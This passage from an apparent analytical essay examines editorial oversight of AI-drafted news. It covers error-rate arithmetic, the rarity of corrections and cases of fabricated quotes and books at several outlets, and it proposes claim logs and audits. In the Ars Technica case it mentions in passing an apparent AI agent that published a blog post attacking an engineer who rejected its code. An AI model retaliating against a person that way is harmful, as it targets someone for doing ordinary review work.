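A strong objection to these calculations is that checking may not be what makes news accurate. Models make fewer mistakes than they used to, and hurried people make plenty. Maier's sources found factual errors in about half of the stories that professionals had written and edited. An unchecked AI article might well be more accurate than those.

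A second formula helps to test this:

Expected published errors = articles × claims per article × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

The error rate here is the share of claims that are false in the draft, before anyone reviews it.

Error rates in news work vary widely with the task. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. Summarising a text that the user supplies is easier. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source doesn't support, and in 2025 the best models had rates below 1% on short documents. When Vectara moved to longer and harder documents later that year, several leading models exceeded 10%.

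If each text contains ten claims and errors fall at random, the broadcasters' result implies that about 2% of claims contain an error. Vectara's results imply roughly 0.1% for short documents and 1% or more when the same models handle harder ones. Russell and colleagues found a hallucination in 41% of the AI-flagged newspaper articles they read, which implies about 5%, even after any editing. All of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better, particularly at sticking to a source. So 2% is a cautious guess for a current tool, and 0.5% seems realistic for simple rewriting.

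The next table compares articles by a reporter who publishes four a day, at the error rate that Maier's study implies, with AI articles that nobody checks. Each article has ten claims.

| Who writes | Articles a day | Published claims that are false | False claims a day | Articles with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter, with editing | 4 | 6.3% | 2.5 | 48% |
| AI, unchecked | 4 | 2% | 0.8 | 18% |
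| AI, unchecked | 52 | 2% | 10.4 | 18% |
| More accurate AI, unchecked | 52 | 0.5% | 2.6 | 5% |

Under these assumptions, the AI would publish far fewer false claims than the reporter if both produced the same number of articles. At Quartz's volume, which is thirteen times the reporter's, it publishes four times as many false claims, although each article is much less likely to contain one. To match the reporter's daily total at that volume, the AI's error rate would have to be one-thirteenth of the reporter's, or just under 0.5%.

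Which column matters depends on whether someone reads the articles or appears in them. Somebody who reads ten articles a day will see fewer errors in the AI copy, however many articles the site publishes. The people in the articles are worse off as a group, because the site makes more false statements about them. If the school roof story had taken a reporter an hour to write, the newspaper might have skipped it, and nobody would have accused the contractor.

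The comparison favors the AI in two ways. Many of the errors that Maier's sources reported were probably small, such as a wrong title or a misspelled name, while a model can invent a safety conviction. A model that only paraphrases news also repeats the original article's errors, which a reporter could correct by phoning the contractor. If 6.3% of the claims in the original are false and the model garbles another 2%, about 8% of the claims in the rewrite are false.

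Volume adds a further difficulty, because the share of errors an editor catches depends on how much time she has. Suppose she can spend five hours a day on checking, enough for 100 claims at three minutes each, and finds nine out of ten of the errors in the claims she checks. That is better than most reviewers managed in the experiments on human review. Suppose also that each article contains ten claims and that 2% of claims in the drafts are false. If the site publishes ten articles a day, she checks every claim, and one false claim gets through every five days. If it publishes 52, she checks fewer than a fifth of the claims, and between eight and nine false ones get through every day. Increasing output about fivefold therefore produces 43 times as many published errors.

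The errors grow so fast because every additional article goes out unchecked once she has used up her five hours. To get back to one error every five days at 52 articles, the model would have to improve from one false claim in 50 to about one in 2,150. These figures assume that she checks claims at random. If she used her 100 checks on accusations and medical advice instead, the total number of errors might barely change, but fewer of them would cause serious harm.

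Improvements of that size may come, perhaps soon for short summaries of a supplied text. But if a new model makes half as many mistakes per article and the publisher more than doubles its output, the total number of mistakes will still rise.

### Accurate text and text an editor can vouch for

If a tool does make only one false claim in 2,150, an editor who approves its drafts unread will almost always approve accurate text. She may still lack grounds to vouch for it.

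Canby's two months with Sheehan's book show the difference. He recalls that the checkers never found an error and ended up begging Sheehan for one little thing they could change. The check made the excerpts no more accurate, but afterward the magazine knew where the claims came from and could have answered a reader who disputed one. Before that, it had only Sheehan's word and reputation, and the same grounds would have seemed good enough for trusting Relotius.

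A defender of AI drafting could reply that a tested record is better grounds for trust than a reputation. People rely on thermometers without asking how each reading came about. An editor could take a random sample of 600 claims from the tool's past drafts and check them properly. If she found no errors, she could be about 95% confident that the tool's error rate on that kind of work was below 0.5%. At three minutes per claim, this would take 30 hours, hardly longer than checking a single day's output at Quartz.

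The test is a sensible use of 30 hours, and it gives the editor grounds for telling readers that her tool rarely makes mistakes. Few newspapers could offer equally good evidence about their reporters. She would have to repeat the test whenever the developer changed the model or the newsroom used it for a different kind of story. Even with a low average error rate, the tool could be weak on rarely mentioned facts, such as the safety record of a small roofing firm.

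The test also does not help her answer the contractor when he calls to ask who said he paid a fine. Knowing that the tool is right 99.5% of the time does not identify the source of that claim. For school term dates or football scores, a low error rate and prompt corrections may be enough for readers. But before a newspaper accuses a named person of breaking the law, someone there should be able to say where the accusation came from.

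## Corrections and consequences when approved AI copy was false

When the roofing contractor calls, the editor finds that nobody at the newspaper knows where the claim about the fine came from. She deletes the sentence from the website and publishes a correction, which may be all the contractor wants if it comes promptly. This is how newspapers answer for most of the errors they admit, without lawyers, but few false statements are ever corrected.

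### What it takes to get a correction

Before a newspaper corrects an error, somebody has to notice it and tell the paper, someone there has to find out what is true, and an editor has to agree to change the text and tell readers about the change. The contractor's complaint is easy to handle because he knows that he never paid a fine, he has a strong reason to call, and the reporter still has the press release. If the model had given the wrong age for the old roof, the few people who knew better would probably not have reported it.

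An editor can also change an online article without adding a note. That helps later readers, but people who read the first version go on believing it. In print, she has to run a notice in a later issue, and many of the original readers won't see it.

The law gives publishers some reasons to correct errors. In California, someone libelled by a newspaper must demand a correction within 20 days of learning about the article to claim more than their financial losses. Even then, they can claim only those losses if the newspaper prints a correction within three weeks, about as prominently as the original. English publishers can reduce what they owe by making a prompt offer of amends. But these rules apply only where somebody could sue, so a newspaper that prints the wrong date for a council meeting gains no legal protection by correcting it.

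The British press regulator IPSO has a broader remit, because its Code applies to any significant inaccuracy. It can require a member newspaper to publish a correction and can decide where it appears. However, it mostly acts on complaints. IPSO received 6,534 complaints in 2025, up from 4,879 the year before, according to Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025*. British newspapers may have become less accurate, or more people may have complained about the same sort of article.

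### Maier's study: 23 corrections for 1,220 flawed stories

Scott Maier's survey of news sources found factual errors in about half of American newspaper stories. In 2007 he published a follow-up on how many of those errors the newspapers corrected. He sent questionnaires about 3,600 stories from ten daily newspapers, including the *Miami Herald* and the *Wichita Eagle*, to a main source named in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events. Maier counted only objective errors, according to Jack Shafer's account in Slate, quoted in NewsBusters' *Rarely Regretting the Errors*.

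Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* says that about 70% of the sources replied, reporting 2,615 factual errors. Maier writes in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk* that he followed up 1,220 stories that sources had identified as factually wrong and found that the newspapers had corrected 23 of them, slightly less than 2%. None of the ten newspapers corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Much of the explanation is that only about one source in ten told the newspaper about the error. Many of the rest considered it too small to matter, while others thought a correction would do little good or feared reprisals.

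Complaining rarely worked, however. When 130 sources asked for a correction, the newspapers published four, or about 3%. At that rate, they would have published about 38 if all 1,220 had asked. Maier writes in Nieman Lab that the *Washington Post*'s ombudsman had found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating back to 2004.

The study's obvious weakness is that it relied on the sources' word that a story was wrong. Some of the newspapers that turned down a request may have been right. But even if half of the 1,220 stories had been accurate, the newspapers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the rest. According to Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007), Maier accepted that correcting every error is not plausible and arguably not desirable. Printing a notice for every misspelled street name would make the important corrections hard to find.

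A short corrections column is poor evidence that a newspaper is accurate. Suppose one newspaper publishes 1,000 false claims a year and corrects 2% of them, while another publishes 200 and corrects 30%. The first prints 20 corrections and the second prints 60, so a reader who judged accuracy by the number of corrections would prefer the first, even though it published five times as many false claims.

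AI drafting could make the count even less informative. When a reporter interviews four people, all four know what they said and will probably look at the article. A draft made from a press release may have only one such reader, the press officer who wrote the release.

### Articles that editors said they had checked

In January 2023, the technology site CNET showed how much the number of corrections depends on whether editors look for errors. The AI models were much weaker than today's, but the editorial process was close to what newsrooms now describe. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running record of AI mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, reproduces an account by CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo. In her account, the personal finance team used an AI tool built in-house to draft 77 short explainers. Editors produced the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts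 before publishing them.

After outsiders found factual errors in one of CNET's AI-generated explainers, its team audited all 77 and corrected 41. The errors were already there the week before, when anyone judging by CNET's corrections would have concluded that the tool rarely made mistakes.

Guglielmo said that a small number of the articles needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults, such as transposed numbers or incomplete company names. Techdirt's *‘AI’ Journalism Continues To Be A Lazy, Error-Prone Mess* (2023) states that more than half had significant errors. That is harsher than CNET's account and doesn't follow from the number of corrections. CNET paused the tool, changed the byline to "CNET Money" and made the AI disclosure clearer. Guglielmo referred to the tool and "our editorial processes" and did not blame any individual. Techdirt reports that within months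 CNET's owner began publishing AI-generated articles on its finance site Bankrate, and that they misstated median incomes and house prices.

The Danish newspaper *Politiken* went further than CNET and admitted that nobody had checked a fact box it published in May 2025, which was wrong about an author's prizes and books. The editor-in-chief, Amalie Kestler, explained that someone had used an open AI tool instead of the newspaper's own, which draws on its archive. Most corrections only replace the wrong fact, but Tobitt reports that *Politiken* also told readers in its correction that its procedures always require human control and approval, and that this control "was not carried out properly".

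In February 2026 the *Baltimore Sun* published two political articles that it labelled as AI-generated and said staff had reviewed. The journalists' union pointed out that one of them twice called Donald Trump, the sitting president, the "former president". According to The Objective's *When The Baltimore Sun can't get journalists to lower their standards*, this cast doubt on the claim of review. The doubt is reasonable, since a political editor should know who is president. But reviewers do miss obvious errors in fluent text, so the mistake alone can't show that nobody read the article. Shen (2026), in *Union denounces AI-generated news stories*, reports that the *Sun*'s management predicted it would publish more such stories.

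An error also got through at the *Daily Beast*, which tried using AI to write its 150-word news summaries, called "cheats". The experiment had guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

### Invented quotations at Ars Technica and the New York Times

A quotation from a public source is one of the easiest claims to check, because an editor can open the source and search for the words. Two well-resourced newsrooms still published invented quotations of this kind within about two months of each other in 2026.

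On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software engineer. He had rejected code from what appeared to be an AI agent, and the agent's account had then published a blog post attacking him. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that weren't in it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reproduces one, in which he appeared to reflect on "the boundary between human intent and machine output". Shambaugh wrote that Ars Technica had never contacted him and that the quotations seemed to be AI hallucinations. The site's readers had begun to notice the problem too, according to Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*.

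Benj Edwards, one of the article's two named reporters, took full responsibility. He said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried an AI tool meant to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's blog. The tool would not process the post, which described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases, mistook them for quotations and did not check them against the original. He added that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had "no role in this error".

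Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised to Shambaugh and to readers. In Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), he called the quotations a serious failure of standards and said that a review of recent work had found no others. The site took down the whole article, on the day of publication according to 404 Media, or two days later according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. Ars Technica said it did not comment on personnel decisions.

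Fisher emphasised that the site's policy already banned unlabelled AI-generated material. But a writer can follow that rule only if he knows when he is pasting such material, and Edwards said he believed the quotations were real. Orland also limited his claim to what he knew, saying he had always followed the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". Either of them could have found out whether the quotations were real by opening Shambaugh's blog.

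The *New York Times* made a similar error on 14 April, in an article about Canadian members of parliament who had switched to the governing Liberals. It quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling them "turncoats" in a March speech and demanding that they resign that night. He had said neither. In an April speech, he had made the milder point that voters should be able to petition to remove such members.

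The reporter was the newspaper's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff. According to a spokesperson who spoke to Cyca (2026) for *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with an AI-generated summary that looked like a transcript. She could therefore have checked the quotation against the video.

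A reader called Iris noticed the false quotation within a day. On 15 April she replied to the reporter's post about the article on the social network Bluesky, saying that she had looked up the March speeches and could not find the quotation. It had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The *Times* corrected the article on 1 May, sixteen days after her reply. The spokesperson explained that the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. An error can therefore stay uncorrected for weeks even when a reader quickly points it out in public, if nobody at the newspaper sees her post.

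The *Times* said in an editors' note that its reporter should have checked the AI tool's answer (reproduced in Willison, 2026). That is true, but the newspaper's AI policy also requires editors to review such work, and the note did not mention any editor.

The *Times* announced no penalty. It later sent what it described as a periodic reminder of its AI rules to all its freelancers, although a staff writer had written the article. Pugliese reported in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers* that there had been no public update on the Poilievre case by then. In March the newspaper had stopped working with Alex Preston, a freelance critic whose AI tool had put material from a *Guardian* review into his own review. Cyca argues that publications dismiss freelancers because it is an easy way to look principled without examining their own processes.

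The comparison is partly fair. Preston had submitted another critic's work as his own, whereas the bureau chief used AI for a search and failed to check the result. But attributing invented words to a politician misleads readers more than an unattributed phrase in a book review does. A staff job doesn't always protect people either, since Edwards was a senior reporter at Ars Technica and lost his job over much the same mistake.

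### A reading list that no editor approved

In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* recommended summer books that did not exist. The list came in a supplement from King Features, a Hearst company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. Freelancer Marco Buscaglia had used an AI agent to produce the list, and readers exposed it on social media.

The newspaper first said that the list "was not created by, or approved by, the Sun-Times newsroom", in a response Jones quoted in Poynter's newsletter. It later explained that its editorial team had not reviewed the supplement before it went into the paper, and admitted that it had not told readers that another company had supplied the section. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* had also printed the list, and its editor called the use of AI a serious breach of the newspaper's policies.

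King Features told the *Sun-Times* that it had a strict policy against using AI to create content, that Buscaglia had not disclosed using it, and that it was ending its relationship with him. Buscaglia accepted the blame, telling NPR, "It's on me 100 percent."

The newspapers assumed that King Features sold reliable copy, and King Features assumed that its freelancer followed the rules. Any of them could have looked up the titles in a few minutes.

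No editor had approved the list, which explains how it got into the newspaper but did little to excuse it. Readers had seen the list in the *Sun-Times*, so they expected the *Sun-Times* to explain it. The newspaper removed the section from its electronic edition and changed its rules for outside content. Under libel law and IPSO's Code, publishers must also answer for material that no editor has signed off.

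### A reporter's name on an article she had not seen

In the Cleveland.com case, nobody has reported a factual error in the article itself. The false statement was the byline.

Editor Chris Quinn's AI rewrite desk turns reporters' notes into articles. CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026) describes two checks, one by the specialist who runs the desk and one by the reporter who supplied the information. Most of these articles carry only the reporter's name, but the "Express Desk" shares the byline if the reporter did little more than forward a press release. Leila Atassi, who oversees the desk, told CJR in February 2026 that the AI tool made errors but that none had been published. Maier's results show that an editor can know only that nobody has found a published error yet.

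In September cleveland.com published an article about a county law director who was stepping down, under the byline of its government reporter, Kaitlin Durbin. Durbin objected on X to the use of her name. She said that she had been on her honeymoon, that she hadn't written or reviewed any of the article, and that it didn't draw on her earlier reporting.

*Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the site removed her name and added a note that a reporter's byline had been "added to the story in error". Quinn called it "a simple mistake, the result of a miscommunication between a couple of editors". He said the site corrected the error as soon as it learned of it from her post, according to *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (Dynamics of Writing, 2026).

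The newspaper has therefore admitted that the byline was wrong. Durbin accuses it of treating her name as its property, which Quinn's account of a mix-up contradicts. According to the site, staff review and edit Express Desk articles, but none of this shows whether anyone checked the facts in this one.

The mistake matters more at Cleveland.com than it would elsewhere, because under the site's system a reporter's name implies that the reporter has verified the article. Fast Company Middle East's *The robot byline is quietly disappearing* argues that a byline has never really meant "I wrote all these words" but rather "I stand by all these words". If so, readers would have understood from Durbin's byline that she vouched for a text she had never seen. The error came to light because she saw her own name, and nobody would have had reason to complain if the site had wrongly named the Express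 Desk.

Another newspaper company may have a policy of using reporters' names without their consent. Pearl, in *A Newspaper Is Allegedly Slapping Humans’ Names on AI Stories*, relays a report by TheWrap about the company's AI tool. A company leader reportedly said of reporters who have no contractual right to remove their byline, "we're going to use their name".

### Whether blame landed on people without control

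The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame the human nearest an automated system, even though that person had little control over it. In her account, blaming that person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve was stuck open. The operators still received much of the blame. An approval log has a similar defect, because it records only that an editor clicked a button.

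Newsroom cases can test Elish's idea. If it holds, the person blamed will have had little control, and blaming them will have spared the system from scrutiny.

| Case | Who the publisher or supplier blamed | Could they have prevented the error? | Known consequence for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | No individual | Not applicable | None announced |
| *Sun-Times* | The freelancer | Yes, by looking up the titles | Lost the client |
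| Ars Technica | Publicly, no named individual; the reporter blamed himself | Yes, by opening the blog | Lost his job |
| *New York Times* | The reporter | Yes, by watching the speech | None announced |
| Cleveland.com | Two or so unnamed editors | Yes, by asking the reporter | None announced |

The first prediction mostly fails. Buscaglia, Edwards and the *Times* bureau chief each chose to use an AI tool and could have checked its output in minutes. Edwards deserves the most sympathy because he was ill, but he says he should have taken the day off. It is fair to hold these writers more responsible than an editor who received their copy, because editors have always trusted reporters to copy quotations accurately, and the person who puts a false sentence into an article can usually check it most easily.

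These cases fit the second prediction better. King Features and Ars Technica cited rules that someone had broken, and the *Times* cited a check that its reporter had not made. These explanations are accurate, but they leave out why nobody else caught the errors, which readers need to know to trust the next article. CNET and *Politiken* told readers more about this, and neither singled out an individual in its public explanation.

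Editors who approve AI-generated copy have so far faced few public consequences. Kevin Edwards, the opinion editor of the *Mississippi Free Press*, is unusual in having taken the blame. After publishing an AI-written column by an author with a false identity, he told readers that "the mistake was mine", explained how he had missed the signs, and pulled three more planned columns. He had chosen the column himself, so his role was more than nominal.

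Executives in these cases mostly apologised. Peter Vandermeersch, former chief executive of the publisher Mediahuis Ireland, was penalised, but as a writer rather than as an executive. A journalist found unverifiable quotations in 15 of his 53 blog posts about journalism, and Mediahuis suspended him from a fellowship. Vandermeersch admitted that he had spotted AI-generated quotations in two posts in late 2025 and had not corrected them.

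No AI developer is known to have paid anything. CNET used its own tool. The *Times* declined to tell Cyca which tool its reporter had used, so readers could not have known which developer to blame.

These examples suggest that, in the roofing case, the reporter who pasted the press release into the AI tool has more to fear than the editor who approved the draft. In the hospital experiment, by contrast, participants blamed the nurse who authorised the system's decisions. One likely reason is that newspapers name their writers but seldom their editors, so readers and employers look first at the byline. An editor's approval, whatever its legal effect, may therefore give her little personal reason to check.

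A reporter in Durbin's position comes closest to being a moral crumple zone. If the article had falsely accused the law director of theft, he and his supporters would have gone to her first, and she would have had to defend an article she had never read. She escaped blame because the article was harmless and she could prove where she had been, but a reporter whose employer adds her name to AI copy as a matter of policy can't rely on either.

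### The errors nobody hears about

These cases are a selected sample, so they can't show how often sign-off works. When an editor deletes a fabrication before publication, no correction appears and no trade journalist writes about it. The checks at Cleveland.com, for example, may have stopped a hundred fabrications without leaving a public record. Publishers also rarely disclose discipline, so an editor in any of these cases may have received a private warning.

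The sample also favours errors that outsiders can find. In all five of the main cases, outsiders or the people affected pointed out the errors. Newsrooms may also find their own mistakes, but a quiet correction seldom causes a scandal. Invented quotations and books are also unusually easy to expose, because Shambaugh knew what he had written and anyone can search for a title. A wrong figure in a summary of a council budget is harder for outsiders to spot.

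Readers are less likely to look for AI errors when they don't know that AI wrote the text. Russell and colleagues' detector flagged about 17,000 American newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as at least partly AI-generated. Only about 5% of such articles disclosed the use of AI, according to Fast Company Middle East.

In the hand-checked sample, 41% of the flagged articles contained a hallucinated claim. If the same share held for all 17,000, nearly 7,000 articles from one summer contained a hallucination. This is a rough estimate, and the true number could be much lower, because the detector makes mistakes and the sample was small. But Tobitt's record, which covers several countries and nearly four years, has only about thirty entries, and some of those involve no factual error. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a writer, editor or publisher who lets a false AI-generated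 sentence through will usually face no public consequence.

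## Ways to make approval carry more weight

Publishers seldom face consequences for false AI copy, so a newspaper that wants an editor's approval to mean more has to change what happens before publication. The most direct change is to give the editor less to review.

### Fewer items for each editor

Scroll's limit on how much AI-assisted copy its staff must review was a response to fatigue, not to a measured rise in missed errors. So the evidence for such limits comes mainly from the laboratory experiments on divided attention and long periods of monitoring.

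A newspaper can use the capacity formula to work out how many claims an editor has time to check, and set that as the daily limit. An editor with four hours a day for checking, at three minutes per claim, can check 80 claims, or eight items of ten claims each. If twelve such items are waiting, the newspaper has to hold four back or pay someone else to check them. The limit should count claims rather than items, because eight long items could contain more than 80 claims.

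Publishers also have to find the four hours of staff time. Annika Ruoranen, who led work on responsible AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, told the Reuters Institute that the middle managers she had to ask to oversee AI were already "super packed" with daily work. A limit makes time for review but doesn't ensure that editors use it. An editor can still approve eight items in ten minutes, and a publisher can avoid the limit by no longer calling the copy AI-assisted.

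Reviewing fewer items won't help much with errors that people miss because they are rare. Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, which keeps screeners alert and shows who is missing things. Jeremy Wolfe's group found in 2007 that people missed fewer rare targets when given short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. A newspaper could plant an invented fine in a few drafts each week, provided its software blocked those drafts from publication. It would have to test for itself whether a method from picture searches works on prose.

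### The power to refuse: the Politico arbitration

An editor with plenty of time still can't do much if her employer publishes whatever the tool produces. Journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News tried to prevent this in their first union contract, ratified in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the company must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect journalists' jobs. Any AI used in newsgathering must meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

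Politico then launched two AI products. "Live Summaries" appeared prominently on the homepage and covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate without human editing. The Capitol AI Report-Builder gave paying subscribers 500-word reports that cited journalists' work by name, and no editor reviewed them. The union filed grievances in August 2024, and the case went to an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision binds both sides.

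In November 2025 he ruled that Politico had broken the contract. He found that the company had left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected and that the reports contained "glaring errors". Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI* reports that he called some of the report-builder's material "erroneous and even absurd". He accepted that AI is better for speed, but thought the tools, as Politico used them, could not match people for accuracy.

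Politico's managers told staff that they respected the decision but that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). After months of further negotiation, the company agreed to close the report-builder and not to revive the summaries (NewsGuild, *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*).

Most of these details come from the winning side. They show that a contract with an outside arbitrator can stop a product, but the ruling took fifteen months, far too long to stop a false sentence about a roofer. The question of oversight was also easy, because nobody had reviewed the output. The arbitrator did not have to decide whether one editor reviewing 200 summaries a night would have been enough.

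The union is now campaigning for journalists to "have the final say in published work". The roofing editor could then hold an item without losing her job or missing a quota, and a manager who overruled her would approve the item under his own name. This would slow publication and give the publisher less control over its output, and a cautious editor could block good stories. A publisher could also easily write the power to hold items into a contract and then discourage editors from using it. If editors approve 5,000 AI drafts in a row without refusing one, either the drafts are excellent or the editors aren't free to refuse them in practice.

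### Records of where a sentence came from

An editor has to notice that the sentence about the fine has no source before they can refuse it. Sannuta Raghu of Scroll has designed a format called the News Atom that keeps a record for each sentence of a story. *Introducing the News Atom* (Raghu, 2025) describes 15 fields, including an identifier, the sentence's role in the story, any attribution such as "according to the police", and the original article. Raghu compares the News Atom to the data a camera stores inside a photograph.

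The format could help with corrections. If a sentence proves false, the publisher marks its record "retracted", or "superseded" if a new sentence replaces it. A newsletter or app that used the same records could then find and remove its own copy of the sentence about the invented fine. Currently, an editor has to remember everywhere the sentence appeared.

However, the format would not have caught the invented fine. In the full specification by Raghu (2025), an AI model fills in most of the fields and a journalist can correct them. The model would probably label the sentence an "observed fact". It would leave the attribution blank, which the format allows for anything except a direct quotation. The status would default to "active", which the specification defines as verified information that is fit for use.

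The review log has a similar gap. It records which model labelled the sentence, who reviewed it, when, and what the reviewer changed. But reviewers can change only the labels and the sentence's grammatical structure, and the log has no entry for "confirmed against a source". An editor could truthfully log the fine as "reviewed" with "no changes needed" without checking it against a source. The design is reasonable for Raghu's purpose of preserving the context of journalism after it leaves the newspaper's website, but it assumes that somebody has already done the reporting.

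Software also makes labeling mistakes. In Raghu's tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always classified speech as a reaction, even when the speech was the main news. The *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) found that only two models reached 80% accuracy at identifying statements attributed to sources, and none scored above 56% at annotating the justification for a source. Newer models probably do better.

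A newsroom that wants to know who checked what needs a different log, organised by claim. For the roofing item, it might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roof cost £240,000 | Press release, second paragraph | Reporter compared the figures | Matches |
| The contractor has worked on six schools | Press release, fourth paragraph | Reporter phoned the firm | Confirmed |
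| The contractor paid a fine in 2023 | None | Reporter searched the release | Delete |

At 30 seconds per claim, filling in the log adds five minutes to a ten-claim item, or an hour to a queue of twelve such items. A newspaper could save time by logging only accusations, quotations, figures and medical advice. With the log, the editor can look up the evidence when the contractor calls instead of asking the model.

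A log of ticked boxes would be weak evidence that an editor had checked the sources. Requiring the editor to paste in the supporting passage is better, because software can confirm that the passage appears in the document, although the passage may not support the claim. Veronika Macurova Krizova of Czech Television, who took part in the working groups for the European code on AI labelling, told the Reuters Institute that "it is very easy not to open the citation snippets". Publishing software could record whether the editor opened the source, but not whether she read it.

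IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, voted on 21 October 2026 to form a working group on machine-readable news that will draw on the News Atom. It has added properties to an existing format to describe how AI helped create an article. While the new standard is still a draft, publishers could ask for a field that distinguishes reviewing the label from verifying the claim.

### Approving the system instead of the article

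Some news organisations approve the software and publish its output without reading each item. The Associated Press began automating company earnings reports in 2014, and its output rose from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. Editors checked every report at first, then published most of them unread once errors had become rare.

That software filled fixed sentences with figures from a data supplier, so an editor could read every sentence it could write in advance, and none could contain an accusation against a roofer. It still made mistakes. In July 2015 it produced a report that Netflix's share price had fallen 71% since January. Nobody had given the software a rule for share splits, and Netflix had split each share into seven. Adjusted for the split, the price had more than doubled.

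The *Los Angeles Times* used a program called Quakebot to write reports from the US Geological Survey's earthquake alerts. On 21 June 2017, Quakebot reported a magnitude 6.8 earthquake near Isla Vista, California, that had happened in 1925. Researchers correcting the earthquake's location in the database had set off a new alert dated 2025. The newspaper deleted the automated tweet. A rule rejecting alerts with future dates would have stopped the report, but someone would have had to anticipate the error to write that rule.

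A language model is much harder to approve in this way because nobody can read all the sentences it might write, so publishers have to rely on testing and monitoring. Reuters has an AI governance committee, chaired by its editor-in-chief, that meets monthly and tests tools against the agency's standards before approving them. Its head of product told CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) that the agency can always hit a "kill switch". Factchequeado, which runs a chatbot for Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with its supplier and does its own evaluation every two weeks.

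Monitoring a system's whole output is also worthwhile, even if editors read every item, because it can reveal faults that no reader of a single article would see. James Fletcher, who leads responsible AI at the BBC, points out that you can tell whether a translation tool favours male pronouns from 10,000 translations, but not from one.

Silence from readers is poor evidence that a system works. Martin Schori, formerly of the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, told CJR that the paper's chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email. He took this to mean that people simply use it. But most people who find an error in a newspaper never report it, and someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may not realise it.

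Approving a system gives the decision to people who can change the tool or switch it off, and who therefore have much of the control. The approval becomes a formality if it stays in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. For example, a committee might approve a tool for summarising council minutes, and six months later the business desk might be using it to draft stories about bankruptcies. An approval should therefore name the task, model, instructions and permitted sources, and it should expire. In the European Union, system approval alone would not replace an AI label.

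### What 300 clean articles can prove

A random audit gives the people who approve a system better evidence than an absence of complaints. The newspaper checks a random sample of whole published articles, rather than individual claims as in the test of 600 claims from a tool's past drafts, and counts the articles with a serious error. If it checks 300 and finds no serious errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such articles have one.

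To see why, suppose that 1% of the tool's articles contain a serious error. Each article in the sample then has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 300 are clean is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. A tool with a higher error rate would pass the audit less often. After a clean audit, dividing three by the number of articles sampled gives a rough upper limit on the tool's error rate, at 95% confidence.

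A single serious error raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, and two raise it to 2.1%. Even a tool that makes a serious error in one article in 200, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of producing the 300 clean articles needed to pass. A publisher might be tempted to repeat the audit until the tool passes. With ten attempts, a tool at the full 1% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the publisher should report every audit it runs.

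The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every article the claim covers had the same chance of selection. If an editor picks the sample, she may avoid the difficult stories.
- The auditors find every serious error in the articles they check. If they find only 60% of them, a clean audit supports a limit of about 1.7%, not 1%.
- The newspaper decided what counts as "serious" before looking at the results.
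- The articles are reasonably independent. Three hundred reports from one faulty spreadsheet are closer to one test than to 300.
- The tool and the way the newsroom uses it stay the same.

Because of the last assumption, the count has to restart whenever the model or prompt changes. The audit measured one combination of model, instructions, sources and type of story. Suppose the newsroom adds "include some background on any companies named" to the prompt. That line could make the model start inventing safety records, and an audit of 300 articles written without it would not detect the problem. The newspaper should ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model, or at least for notice of changes.

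Checking 300 articles takes 150 hours, at ten claims per article and three minutes per claim. A newsroom that publishes 200 AI-assisted stories a day could reasonably do this a few times a year. A newspaper that publishes ten a day would have to check everything it published for a month to reach 300.

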